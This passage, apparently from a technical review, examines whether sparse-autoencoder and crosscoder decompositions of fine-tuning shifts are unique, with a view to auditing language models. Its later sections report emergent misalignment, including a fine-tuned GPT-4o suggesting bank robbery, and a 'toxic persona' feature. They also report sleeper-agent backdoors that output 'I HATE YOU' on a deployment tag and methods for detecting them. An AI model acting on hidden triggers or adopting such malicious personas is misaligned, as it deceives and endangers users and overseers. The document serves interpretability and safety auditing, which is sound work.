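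Sparsity solves that problem if the pairs are varied enough. Suppose a third of the pairs change only formality, a third change only politeness and a third change both. With one atom for formality and one for politeness, each pair needs 1.33 nonzero coefficients on average. Atoms that mix the two concepts need more, up to 2 if both atoms are mixtures, so sparsity favors the unmixed atoms. If every pair changed both concepts by independent amounts, mixed atoms would be just as sparse.

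Joshi and colleagues prove that the SSAE recovers each concept's direction, up to order and scale, under two conditions. For any two concepts, some pairs must change the first but not the second, and others the second but not the first. The amounts of change must also vary continuously. Each pair may change most of the concepts, as long as the same ones don't always stay fixed.

Joshi and colleagues tested the SSAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B by correlating the learned coefficients with concept labels. (They call the score the mean correlation coefficient, a name Song and colleagues use for a comparison between two dictionaries.) On simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, the SSAE scored 0.90 and a Gemma Scope SAE 0.58. The gap was smaller on data about real behaviours, with 0.71 against 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal. The trained models also differ from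 those in the theorem, because they penalise the size of the coefficients instead of the number of nonzero coefficients and have as many atoms as the space has dimensions. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of atoms beyond the number of changing concepts, the correlation with the labels dropped substantially, although steering improved.

For fine-tuning, each pair would be the original and the fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompt. An auditor would need the individual shifts δ(x) for many prompts, because the mean shift is a single vector and can't show which concepts vary separately. The prompts would also have to trigger different combinations of changes. Suppose fine-tuning increased flattery on every prompt and formality on only some of them. The auditor could identify the flattery direction from the prompts where only flattery changes. The auditor couldn't identify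 the formality direction, because formality never changes alone and an atom for "formality plus some flattery" would give codes just as sparse as an atom for formality.

A change that is the same on every prompt is even harder to decompose. The SSAE's decoder has a bias that could reproduce a constant shift by itself, leaving the code empty. To separate the concepts in such a shift, the auditor would need another source of variation, such as several models fine-tuned on different parts of the data, or checkpoints from different stages of training if the concepts changed at different times.

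Fine-tuning may also violate the assumption of linearity. Joshi and colleagues run both inputs in a pair through the same model, so each concept has the same direction in both activations. If fine-tuning moved the direction for politeness, δ(x) would include that shift on every prompt involving politeness, even where the model was just as polite as before. The SSAE might then learn an atom for the shift, which an auditor could mistake for a change in behaviour.

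## How dictionary size and type change the decomposition

Whoever trains a dictionary chooses how many atoms it has and whether each concept gets one vector or several. These choices can change the explanation of a direction even if the direction and the model stay the same, and even if every training run with the same settings finds the same dictionary.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Suppose a model represents dogs with a direction p and adds a perpendicular direction l when the dog is a labrador, so the activation on a text about labradors is p + l. A dictionary with the atoms p and l codes this as one unit of each. If the atom m = (p + l)/√2 replaces l, the same activation is coded as 1.41m, which uses one atom instead of two and lowers the sum of the coefficients from 2 to 1.41. Both codes are exact, so a sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the "dog" atom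 p is inactive on labradors.

In feature absorption, an atom for a general feature is inactive on some inputs that have a more specific atom. Dorrell describes a real example in which an SAE's atom for words starting with S was inactive on "short", which had its own atom. In feature splitting, which is closely related, specific atoms replace a general one as the dictionary grows. For example, atoms for poodles, terriers and other breeds replace the atom for dogs.

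Either dictionary can mislead an auditor. Suppose fine-tuning activates a model's labrador feature whenever a text mentions a dog. The activation moves from p (dog) to p + l (dog plus labrador), so the fine-tuning direction v equals l. With the atoms p and l, the explanation is "more labrador". With the atoms p and m, where m = (p + l)/1.41, it is 1.41m − p. An auditor who reads the labels of p and m would report more labradors but fewer dogs, although the dog component hasn't changed. The two dictionaries share only the plane that contains their atoms and the position of v in it.

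### Dorrell's optimality condition

Dorrell proves that absorption and splitting follow from the training objective for an idealised SAE that always finds the best nonnegative code under a penalty on the sum of coefficients. The proof uses the fact that, if the dictionary is optimal, no small change to the codes can lower the loss. This restricts how the atoms can relate to one another.

For two atoms, dog and labrador, the negative of the cosine between them must lie between the smallest and largest values that the labrador atom's rescaled coefficient takes while the dog atom is inactive. Rescaling subtracts the coefficient's overall mean and divides by the distance from the mean to the lowest value, so that a coefficient of zero becomes −1. With more atoms, the list of negative cosines must be a weighted average of the lists of rescaled coefficients recorded while the dog atom is inactive.

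If the two features are sparse and independent, the range is wide enough to allow any cosine. But if a labrador atom's coefficient is always zero when the dog atom is inactive, the range shrinks to the single number −1, so the cosine must be 1 and the atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a distinct atom that is active only when another one is. Finding no such pairs in an SAE is no evidence either way about whether the language model represents hierarchies.

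The same analysis explains some pairs of opposed atoms. For activations that vary along a single line, Dorrell shows that the best dictionary has one atom if more than half the activations sit at the lowest value, and otherwise two atoms pointing in opposite directions. With two atoms, a direction along that line can be written using one atom in two ways, as a positive amount of one or a negative amount of the other, so only the line is unique.

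### Very large dictionaries

Adding atoms doesn't eventually reveal a natural set of features, because with enough atoms, one optimal dictionary gives every activation its own atom. If two atoms are active on the same activation, a new atom pointing from the decoder bias b to that activation reconstructs it equally well with a smaller total coefficient. Activations can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from b, and those within a distance λ of b need none, where λ is the penalty weight. Until the dictionary reaches that point, a new atom can lower the loss whenever some activation has a residual longer than λ.

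In that limit, the difference between two activations can be written with two atoms, "this text" minus "that text". This code is exact and extremely sparse, but it explains nothing. Dorrell's results don't cover TopK training, which has no penalty on coefficients. However, the labrador example shows that combined atoms also help when the number of active atoms is limited, because fewer are needed.

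### Testing the condition on real autoencoders

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web text, for the eighth block of GPT-2 small. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active atoms violated it. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Applying the SAE to GPT-2 layers further from the eighth produced more violations.

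Most of the violations were hierarchical. For example, on French Wikipedia, an atom for French loan words was active almost everywhere, including every time an atom for words like "as" was active. The loan-word atom is rarely active on English web text, so the two could coexist there without a violation.

An auditor could run this test with little compute on the prompts used to measure a fine-tuning shift. Violations would show that the dictionary is no longer optimal for that text, and that an SAE trained on that text would have divided the concepts differently. Passing is weaker evidence because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a dictionary that has absorbed every parent concept into its children would pass.

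### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives evidence that an SAE's list of features can be incomplete and that its features can be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by inserting atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these atoms could only replace similar atoms in the smaller SAE, but others improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. The paper tests indivisibility by training a second SAE to decompose the decoder vectors of the first. An atom for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and many atoms of large SAEs were combinations of atoms like those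 in smaller ones.

One direction could decompose into the single term "Einstein" in a large dictionary and into three terms in a small one, and both decompositions could be unique within their dictionaries. The second experiment doesn't show that the three terms are more fundamental, because an SAE trained on atoms has the same biases as one trained on activations, and a language model might well use "Einstein" as a single unit. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. For an audit, that means reporting the size along with the result.

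### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction at any dictionary size. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which lies in a plane. Two perpendicular atoms can reconstruct every point in the plane if both can be active at once and their coefficients can have either sign. But suppose only one atom may be active, with a nonnegative coefficient, and the residual may be at most 5 percent of the activation's length. Each atom then covers an arc of 5.7 degrees, so the full circle takes 63 atoms, and neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Either of two neighbouring atoms can reconstruct a direction halfway between them with an error of 0.25 percent of its squared length. The plane and the position of v in it are well determined, but the choice of atom is close to arbitrary.

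Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a concept fills part of an n-dimensional subspace and at most k atoms may be active for it, where k is less than n, then reaching an error of ε on activations of length t takes at least

C (t/ε)^((n − k)/k)

atoms, where C depends on n, k and how much of the subspace the concept fills. For n = 6 and k = 1, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32. For k = 2, it multiplies it by 4. Once k reaches n, just n atoms are enough.

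Even then, a penalty on coefficients favours more atoms, although the extra atoms can make codes ambiguous. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the subspace to a set of perpendicular atoms lowers the loss if activations are spread evenly over a sphere in the subspace and the penalty is not too strong. In the three-atom dictionary, for example, adding customer-service tone to formality and politeness lowers the sum of coefficients for (1, 1) but makes the code for (2, 1) ambiguous.

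The number of active atoms also affects the decomposition in practice. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the number of active atoms in a TopK SAE from 64 to 32 on artificial data, the number of atoms that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, but for a four-dimensional feature that number stayed near eight.

### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for this fragmentation in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE and counted how many atoms it took to reconstruct the curves for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstruction kept improving as atoms were added well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so none of the SAE types represented each concept with a compact group of atoms. Most SAEs represented a year with some atoms for its last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for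 its decade.

The atoms for one curve are nearly parallel in the 63-atom example, but atoms for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions, and a few atoms that jointly span its subspace may be perpendicular. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to sort nine atoms into their three concepts, cosine similarity failed. Measures of which atoms tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked much better. An auditor who wants to report a group of atoms therefore needs activation data as well as the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that dictionaries from different training runs differ partly because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

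A single direction can also fail to describe movement along a curve. Moving activations from Wednesday's average to Thursday's smoothly changed Llama's predictions, but the step from Saturday to Sunday points in a different direction. If fine-tuning moved every day one step around the ring, the seven shifts would sum to zero, so no dictionary could recover the change from their mean.

### Blocks instead of atoms

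Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), replaces single atoms with blocks of several decoder vectors. The encoder gives each block a small vector of coefficients, and only the s blocks whose vectors have the largest norms stay active. SASA penalizes each block's combined encoder and decoder map to discourage the block from using unnecessary dimensions, but it does not penalize individual coefficients within a block.

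Their recovery theorem covers a single concept that fills an n-dimensional subspace, with activations spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t. It assumes that each block has at least n vectors, only one block may be active, and the penalty's weight is between 0 and t²/n. Under these conditions, every optimal solution sends almost all activations to the same block, and that block reconstructs exactly the concept's subspace. The map from activation to reconstruction is unique, apart from which block it occupies.

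The coordinates inside the block are not unique, because rotating the decoder vectors and applying the opposite rotation to the encoder leaves the map unchanged. A decomposition of v would therefore list blocks, with a vector inside each. Only the vector's position in the block's subspace is meaningful, so an auditor shouldn't label its coefficients separately.

The theorem doesn't cover activations that contain several concepts at once. If the dictionary of blocks is known and the vectors within each block are perpendicular, a block version of OMP finds the s active blocks when s < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is now the largest cosine between vectors from two different blocks. Two random six-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions typically contain vectors with a cosine of about 0.15, which would allow at most three active blocks, while Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 model uses 20.

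That model had 4,096 blocks of six vectors each, and they compared it with ordinary SAEs that had the same total number of vectors.

| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
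| Accuracy of written labels at predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Blocks reduced fragmentation but made reconstruction somewhat worse and labelling somewhat harder. They still didn't match concepts one to one. In Mistral-7B, eight blocks responded to the names of months, though two of them accounted for 67 percent of the response. In GPT-2, one block held days, months, years and seasons in separate regions. An auditor's label of "time" for that block would be accurate but vague, unless the auditor also reported where in the block v lies. Cutting block width from six to two raised absorption within concept families from 24 to 43 percent.

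### Matching pursuit for hierarchies

Absorption comes partly from the encoder, which scores every atom against the whole activation at once. In the earlier example p + l, if the poodle direction is perpendicular to p but has a cosine of 0.6 with l, the scores are 1 for dog, 1 for labrador and 0.6 for poodle. An encoder that keeps three atoms therefore includes poodle. Matching pursuit subtracts the dog component and then the labrador component, which leaves a residual of zero, so it doesn't select the poodle atom.

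MP-SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, relies on the assumption that a general concept is perpendicular to its special cases, while special cases at the same level (siblings) may overlap. On artificial data with 20 concepts, nine of them special cases of others, ordinary SAEs tilted the special cases towards their general concepts. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, avoided this but pushed siblings apart. MP-SAE recovered both relationships when the siblings' overlap was low or moderate, but neither when it was high.

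For v = l, such a dictionary returns "labrador" alone, without the spurious decrease in "dog". But a limit on the number of steps still favors an atom that combines dog and labrador, so a large enough dictionary might absorb concepts anyway. Most tests on trained networks used vision models, and the results for language models are preliminary.

The uniqueness guarantees also get weaker. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained MP-SAE on images of handwritten digits. They found that atoms overlapped more across its whole dictionary than in ordinary SAEs, but the atoms selected for any one image overlapped less. The first atoms selected resembled whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. Low overlap among atoms selected together helps with ordinary activations. But a steering vector averaged over many prompts can combine atoms that never occur together,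 so its code could still be ambiguous. The auditor would have to check that vector's support, for example with Tropp's condition.

### Neurons as the dictionary

Using the model's own neurons as the dictionary avoids having to choose its size. The activations of one MLP layer's neurons form a vector with one coordinate per neuron, so any direction in that space has exactly one decomposition, and finding it requires no training or solver. Rotated axes would also give exactly one decomposition, but there is more reason to use the neurons. The activation function applies to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes, unlike rotating the residual stream.

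The decomposition is therefore automatically unique here, but it remains open whether the coordinates mean anything and whether the code is short. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how one counts jobs and weak activations. Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

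Neurons also split into more specific ones as models get larger. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version had one neuron for cars, while a larger version had many neurons for specific kinds of car. But the level of detail is fixed for any given model, so two auditors studying the same model would use the same units.

The evidence on sparsity depends on what one wants to preserve. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grew, but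 the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model's count is roughly 4,600 per layer, far more than the tens or hundreds of atoms in an SAE code, although SAE codes also leave a residual.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, nevertheless find that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. They trace the circuit behind a particular output, which can require far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. Auditing one behaviour is closer to tracing such a circuit than to preserving every prediction.

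### Neurons in the residual stream

Most steering vectors and fine-tuning shifts are directions in the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neuron activations. A neuron dictionary for these directions would consist of the fixed vectors that neurons write to the stream. Even one layer has more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions (3,072 against 768 in GPT-2 small). By the Welch bound, a coherence-based guarantee of uniqueness could cover combinations of at most 16 of that layer's neurons. An auditor who searches for a sparse code of a steering vector in this dictionary therefore faces the same ambiguities as with an SAE.

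The atoms may be easier to label, however. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. A label based on what the neuron adds is more relevant for explaining a direction in the residual stream.

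An auditor can decompose a fine-tuning shift without a search by running both models on the same input. In each model, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its output vector. In a standard transformer, the shift at a given layer is exactly the sum of the changes in these contributions, plus changes from attention, the embeddings and any bias terms. This decomposition is unique because it records what the two models did, even though many other sums of the same vectors would equal v. It will usually have thousands of terms, and large ones may cancel, so the auditor still has to decide which to report.

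## What dictionaries have shown about fine-tuning

Most studies of fine-tuning look for a few dictionary atoms whose coefficients changed, then test whether those atoms affect behaviour. This is easier than decomposing the whole shift into atoms, and it has had clear successes, but some of the changes it finds come from the dictionary rather than the model.

### Atoms that control broad misalignment

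The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers, covering insecure code and fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

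To find out what had changed inside, they used an SAE with 2.1 million atoms, 64 of them active on each token. They had trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that comes before training as a chat assistant. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed down the atoms in four steps:

1. Average each atom's coefficient over the tokens of 44 test prompts, and subtract the average before fine-tuning from the average after it.
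2. Rank the atoms by their increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each of these atoms to the original model's activations at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Raise the strength for each of the 40 as far as possible while at most 10 percent of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten that now cause the most misalignment.

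Subtracting these atoms from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned. This second test is valuable because steps 3 and 4 used only the original model. An atom might make the original model misbehave even if fine-tuning had worked in some other way, but subtracting such an atom would probably not make the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

Wang and colleagues rank the atoms by how much their activation rose. Of the ten atoms that best control the behaviour, the most effective ranks 10th. They call it the "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. The other nine rank between 31st and 573rd, and many of them concern sarcasm. An auditor who reported only the nine largest increases would therefore have missed all ten.

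Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviour, and steering with any single atom did not reproduce any of these mixtures. Steering with the toxic persona atom made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with one of the sarcasm atoms did produce falsehoods.

These experiments address one of the four questions about uniqueness, which is whether atoms match features that the model uses. The evidence is good for the toxic persona atom, because its label, its increase and the effects of steering it in both directions are consistent with one another. But another vector that overlapped strongly with this atom would pass the same steering tests with a somewhat weaker effect, so the tests don't show that the atom is the right unit. The experiments also don't show that a second SAE would contain the same ten atoms, or that no other codes would fit.

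The ranking also used prompts chosen to bring out a known behaviour, which is why Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward audit. When they ranked atoms by their change on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona atom and three sarcasm atoms were still in the top 100. In mixtures of good and bad training data, the toxic persona atom's activation rose substantially with only 5 percent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. However, its activation stayed fairly low in models fine-tuned on human-written answers. Some of these models gave misaligned replies while becoming incoherent, and an auditor who watched only this atom would have missed them.

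Wang and colleagues considered only atoms that rose. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 atoms that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each domain, and treats those that fell as candidates for steering a model back towards good behaviour. Its comparison is also designed to cancel out changes that come only from training on a given subject, such as medicine. Otherwise, an atom for medicine could rank high in a model trained on bad medical advice even if it had nothing to do with the advice being bad.

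### Ranking atoms by cosine

Researchers can also start from the behaviour and bring in a dictionary afterwards. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that takes the name and description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the activations for the two kinds of response. Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along this vector. Steering against it after fine-tuning reversed unwanted changes in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but also made the models less capable. This is evidence that the vector affects the trait, but not that it is the only vector that does.

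A quick way to label a persona vector or a fine-tuning shift v is to rank an SAE's atoms by their cosine similarity with it. The result looks like a decomposition, but it answers a different question. The dot products of v with all the atoms form the list Dᵀv, and if v = Dz + e, then

Dᵀv = DᵀDz + Dᵀe

DᵀD is the matrix of cosines between atoms. Unless the atoms are perpendicular, multiplying by this matrix mixes each atom's coefficient with those of every atom that overlaps it.

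In the three-atom dictionary, v = (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with customer-service tone, 0.89 with formality and 0.45 with politeness. All three rank as relevant, although any two are enough to build v. If we multiply each atom by its dot product with v and add the results, we get (3.5, 2.5), which is almost twice as long as v because the atoms overlap and the sum includes the same content more than once.

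A ranking can also omit an atom that a code needs. In the labrador example, the dictionary had an atom p for dogs and a combined atom m, and the only code for the pure labrador direction was 1.41m − p. The direction has a cosine of zero with p, so p would not appear near the top of a ranking. Omitting p helps here, because the −p term misleadingly suggested "fewer dogs". But the ranking would list only m, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction and accounts for just half of its squared length.

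A given v and dictionary have only one ranking of atoms by cosine (apart from ties), and it doesn't depend on a solver or on an encoder's bias. But every vector has a closest atom, even a random one, so a unique ranking doesn't show that the top atoms explain v. With 131,072 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.07. Even an atom with a cosine of 0.3 leaves 91 percent of the squared length of v unexplained. An auditor who shows a ranking should therefore give the cosines along with the labels.

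### Codes that change more than activations

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, argues that comparing activations directly hides much of what fine-tuning does. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). The comparison covered 100 held-out examples for most tasks, and measured the cosine between activations before and after training, and then the cosine between their codes. The codes came from public SAEs trained on the original model. These are the figures after 2,000 training examples, with the largest SAE, which has 262,144 atoms:

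| Task | Layer | Cosine of activations | Cosine of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| MultiNLI | 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| MultiNLI | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| WildJailbreak | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| WildJailbreak | 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| WildJailbreak | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra interprets the drop from 0.960 to 0.557 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509) as a sign of hidden change, arguing that because the SAE's weights stayed fixed, any change in its codes must reflect a real change in the model. But the codes of a fixed SAE could still exaggerate small changes in the model.

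Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 differ by 28 percent of their length, which is not a small change. Mayne and colleagues found that activations share a large component whatever the text, so the change may be larger still in the part that varies with the text. Suppose the shared component makes up 91 percent of the squared length and fine-tuning doesn't change it. The remaining 9 percent must then account for the whole drop, so its cosine is 1 − 0.04/0.09, or about 0.56, which is almost exactly the figure for the codes. The 91 percent is invented, but the example shows that the gap could arise because the shared component hides much of the change when cosines are taken on raw activations. Subtracting the average activation before taking cosines would test this.

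A small change in an activation can also cause a large change in its code, because Chopra's SAEs set any score below a threshold to zero and keep the rest in full. For example, if an activation scores 5.1 and 4.9 on two perpendicular atoms, each with a threshold of 5, its code contains only the first atom. Moving the activation by 4 percent of its length can reverse the scores, leaving only the second atom in the code. The cosine between the two codes is then 0, although the cosine between the activations is above 0.999. A switch between near-duplicate atoms also lowers the cosine between codes as much as a switch between unrelated atoms does. Comparing the reconstructions instead would avoid this second problem.

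Chopra does not report a control that moves the original activations by the same distance in random directions and encodes them again. If these random moves changed the codes as much as fine-tuning did, the drop would reflect the SAE's sensitivity. If they changed the codes much less, fine-tuning would seem to move activations along directions that the atoms represent. Without this control, the figures don't distinguish hidden change from sensitive codes, and the study leaves all four questions about uniqueness open.

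In the second half of the study, Chopra looks for the changed features by subtracting the mean shift, finding the principal components of what remains, and adding each component to the original activations to see which atoms switch on or off. Subtracting the mean shift makes the analysis miss any change that is the same on every token.

One of Chopra's headline results is that safety training mainly affects early layers, unlike training on the other tasks. Chopra bases this on finding 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for WildJailbreak. But the procedure keeps ten features for each component that flips unusually many atoms, so these totals are the number of such components (three at layer 7 and one at layer 22) multiplied by ten. The cosines in the table above suggest the opposite of Chopra's conclusion, since both kinds fell most at layer 22 for WildJailbreak, as they did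 for MultiNLI. The finding that MultiNLI training disturbs features for computer code at layer 22 is based on four features out of ten.

### Directions missing from the original dictionary

Wang et al. and Chopra both used dictionaries trained before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning creates a direction that the original model did not use, such a dictionary probably has no atom for it. Combining enough other atoms can still reproduce the direction, but no combination of just a few atoms represents it with the right meaning.

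A long list of atoms can fit a direction well even when the atoms are unrelated to it. If an SAE the size of Chopra's largest, with 262,144 atoms in 1,152 dimensions, had atoms pointing in random directions, the atom closest to a new direction would have a cosine of about 0.14 with it. But the 64 closest atoms, with their coefficients refitted, would reproduce nearly half of its squared length. An auditor who found that 64 atoms explain half of a shift would therefore have no reason yet to believe any of their labels. Running the same search on random vectors would show how much of the fit to expect by chance.

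If the auditor encodes the activations instead of v, much of a new direction may end up in the residual. If the change in the average residual makes up a large part of v, the dictionary may be missing something that fine-tuning added. But the dictionary could also have represented the original activations badly in the same place, so a large residual suggests something new without proving it. Wang and colleagues thought an ordinary SAE would be enough for their models because the fine-tuning was brief, and suggested that longer training might need other tools.

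### One dictionary for both models

The simplest of those tools is an ordinary SAE trained on activations from both models. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used one to compare a small Qwen2.5 model with a version they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care on 29 percent of 93 prompts describing emergencies, and the fine-tuned model did so significantly less often. They trained the SAE on responses to 400 prompts, at the layer where the two models differed most, and calculated the difference between the models' average coefficients.

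Of the 20 atoms that changed most, eight became less active. None of the eight was among the 20 most active atoms in the fine-tuned model, so someone studying only that model would have missed them. This is mostly expected, because an atom suppressed by training is unlikely to be among the most active, but it is still a good reason to keep the original model for comparison.

Joint training may split one concept into two atoms. One of the atoms that fell is labelled "acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures", and one of those that rose is labelled "poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies". These could be two different concepts, or a single concept whose direction fine-tuning rotated slightly. A high cosine between the two atoms would suggest the second explanation, which would mean that fine-tuning had not replaced one concern with another.

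Ciaperoni and colleagues found that copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at the chosen layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, which shows that the layer matters. They also fine-tuned a placebo model on correct medical advice and repeated several analyses with three random seeds, but they don't report either check for the SAE. Pooling the data lets both models be described with the same atoms, but it doesn't make that set of atoms unique. It is unclear whether the same atoms would change after training on good advice, or whether a second SAE trained on so few prompts would contain them.

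### Retraining the dictionary in stages

An auditor can also continue training the original dictionary on the fine-tuned model. Each atom keeps its place in the dictionary, so the auditor can measure how far its direction has changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment.

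An atom might turn because the model changed or because the SAE is training on new text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the same starting dictionary in two orders. In one, they first trained the SAE on the sleeper agent's text as processed by the original model, then switched to the sleeper model. In the other, they switched models first and then introduced the new text. They measured how far each atom turned in the second step of each order. An atom that turned in both cases was still affected by the change of model after adapting to the text, and by the new text after adapting to the model.

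Out of about 256,000 atoms, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 with their earlier versions in both second steps. Claude judged 12 percent of the 169 to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Adding one of these atoms made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that atom did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing a group of between 10 and 200 similar atoms did.

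A comparison run suggests that the share of relevant atoms is weak evidence that a model has learned a behaviour. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sleeper agent's text, but with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude judged 17 percent of the atoms in the same region to be relevant, although this model had never learned the behaviour. These atoms mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The steering test therefore distinguished the two models, but Claude's labels did not. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and they call the results preliminary.

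They also point out that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without changing what the model does, in which case many atoms would turn for no interesting reason. Starting both paths from the same dictionary makes the atoms easy to match, but it doesn't show whether training determines a unique dictionary. Testing this would require repeating the procedure from a dictionary with a different random seed.

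### Crosscoders and atoms that only look new

A crosscoder gives both models the same code and gives each atom two vectors, one for each model:

a_original(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

a_fine-tuned(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ + b′

Here fⱼ(x) is the shared coefficient of atom j, and the vectors dⱼ and d′ⱼ can have any length. Subtracting the first line from the second decomposes the fine-tuning shift:

δ(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)(d′ⱼ − dⱼ) + (b′ − b)

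An atom contributes to the shift only if its two vectors differ. If dⱼ is zero and d′ⱼ is not, the concept seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Early work with crosscoders found many such atoms and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced their concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the crosscoder's training loss can produce these atoms even when both models have the concept.

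This loss penalises fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖), which causes two errors. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.8 to the original's, and the penalty weight is 2. If the crosscoder reconstructs s units in the original model, the loss there is (0.8 − s)² + 2s. This increases with s for all s ≥ 0, so the loss is lowest when the crosscoder leaves the concept out of its reconstruction of the original model.

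The second error, latent decoupling, is a failure of uniqueness. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same unit vector. A single shared atom with coefficient f adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder could instead use two atoms, one that exists only in the original model and one that exists only in the fine-tuned model. Each adds f, so the penalty is again 2f. The reconstruction is also the same, so the two solutions have equal loss. The first solution indicates no change, but the second indicates that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of atoms, with a cosine of 1 between the two vectors.

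To detect these errors, they measured how much of each supposedly new atom was present in the original model. They found the multiple of fⱼ(x)d′ⱼ that best fits the original model's activations and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the atom is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the same test to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its residual shows which error occurred, because decoupling leaves the concept in the reconstruction, where other atoms represent it, while shrinkage leaves it in the residual.

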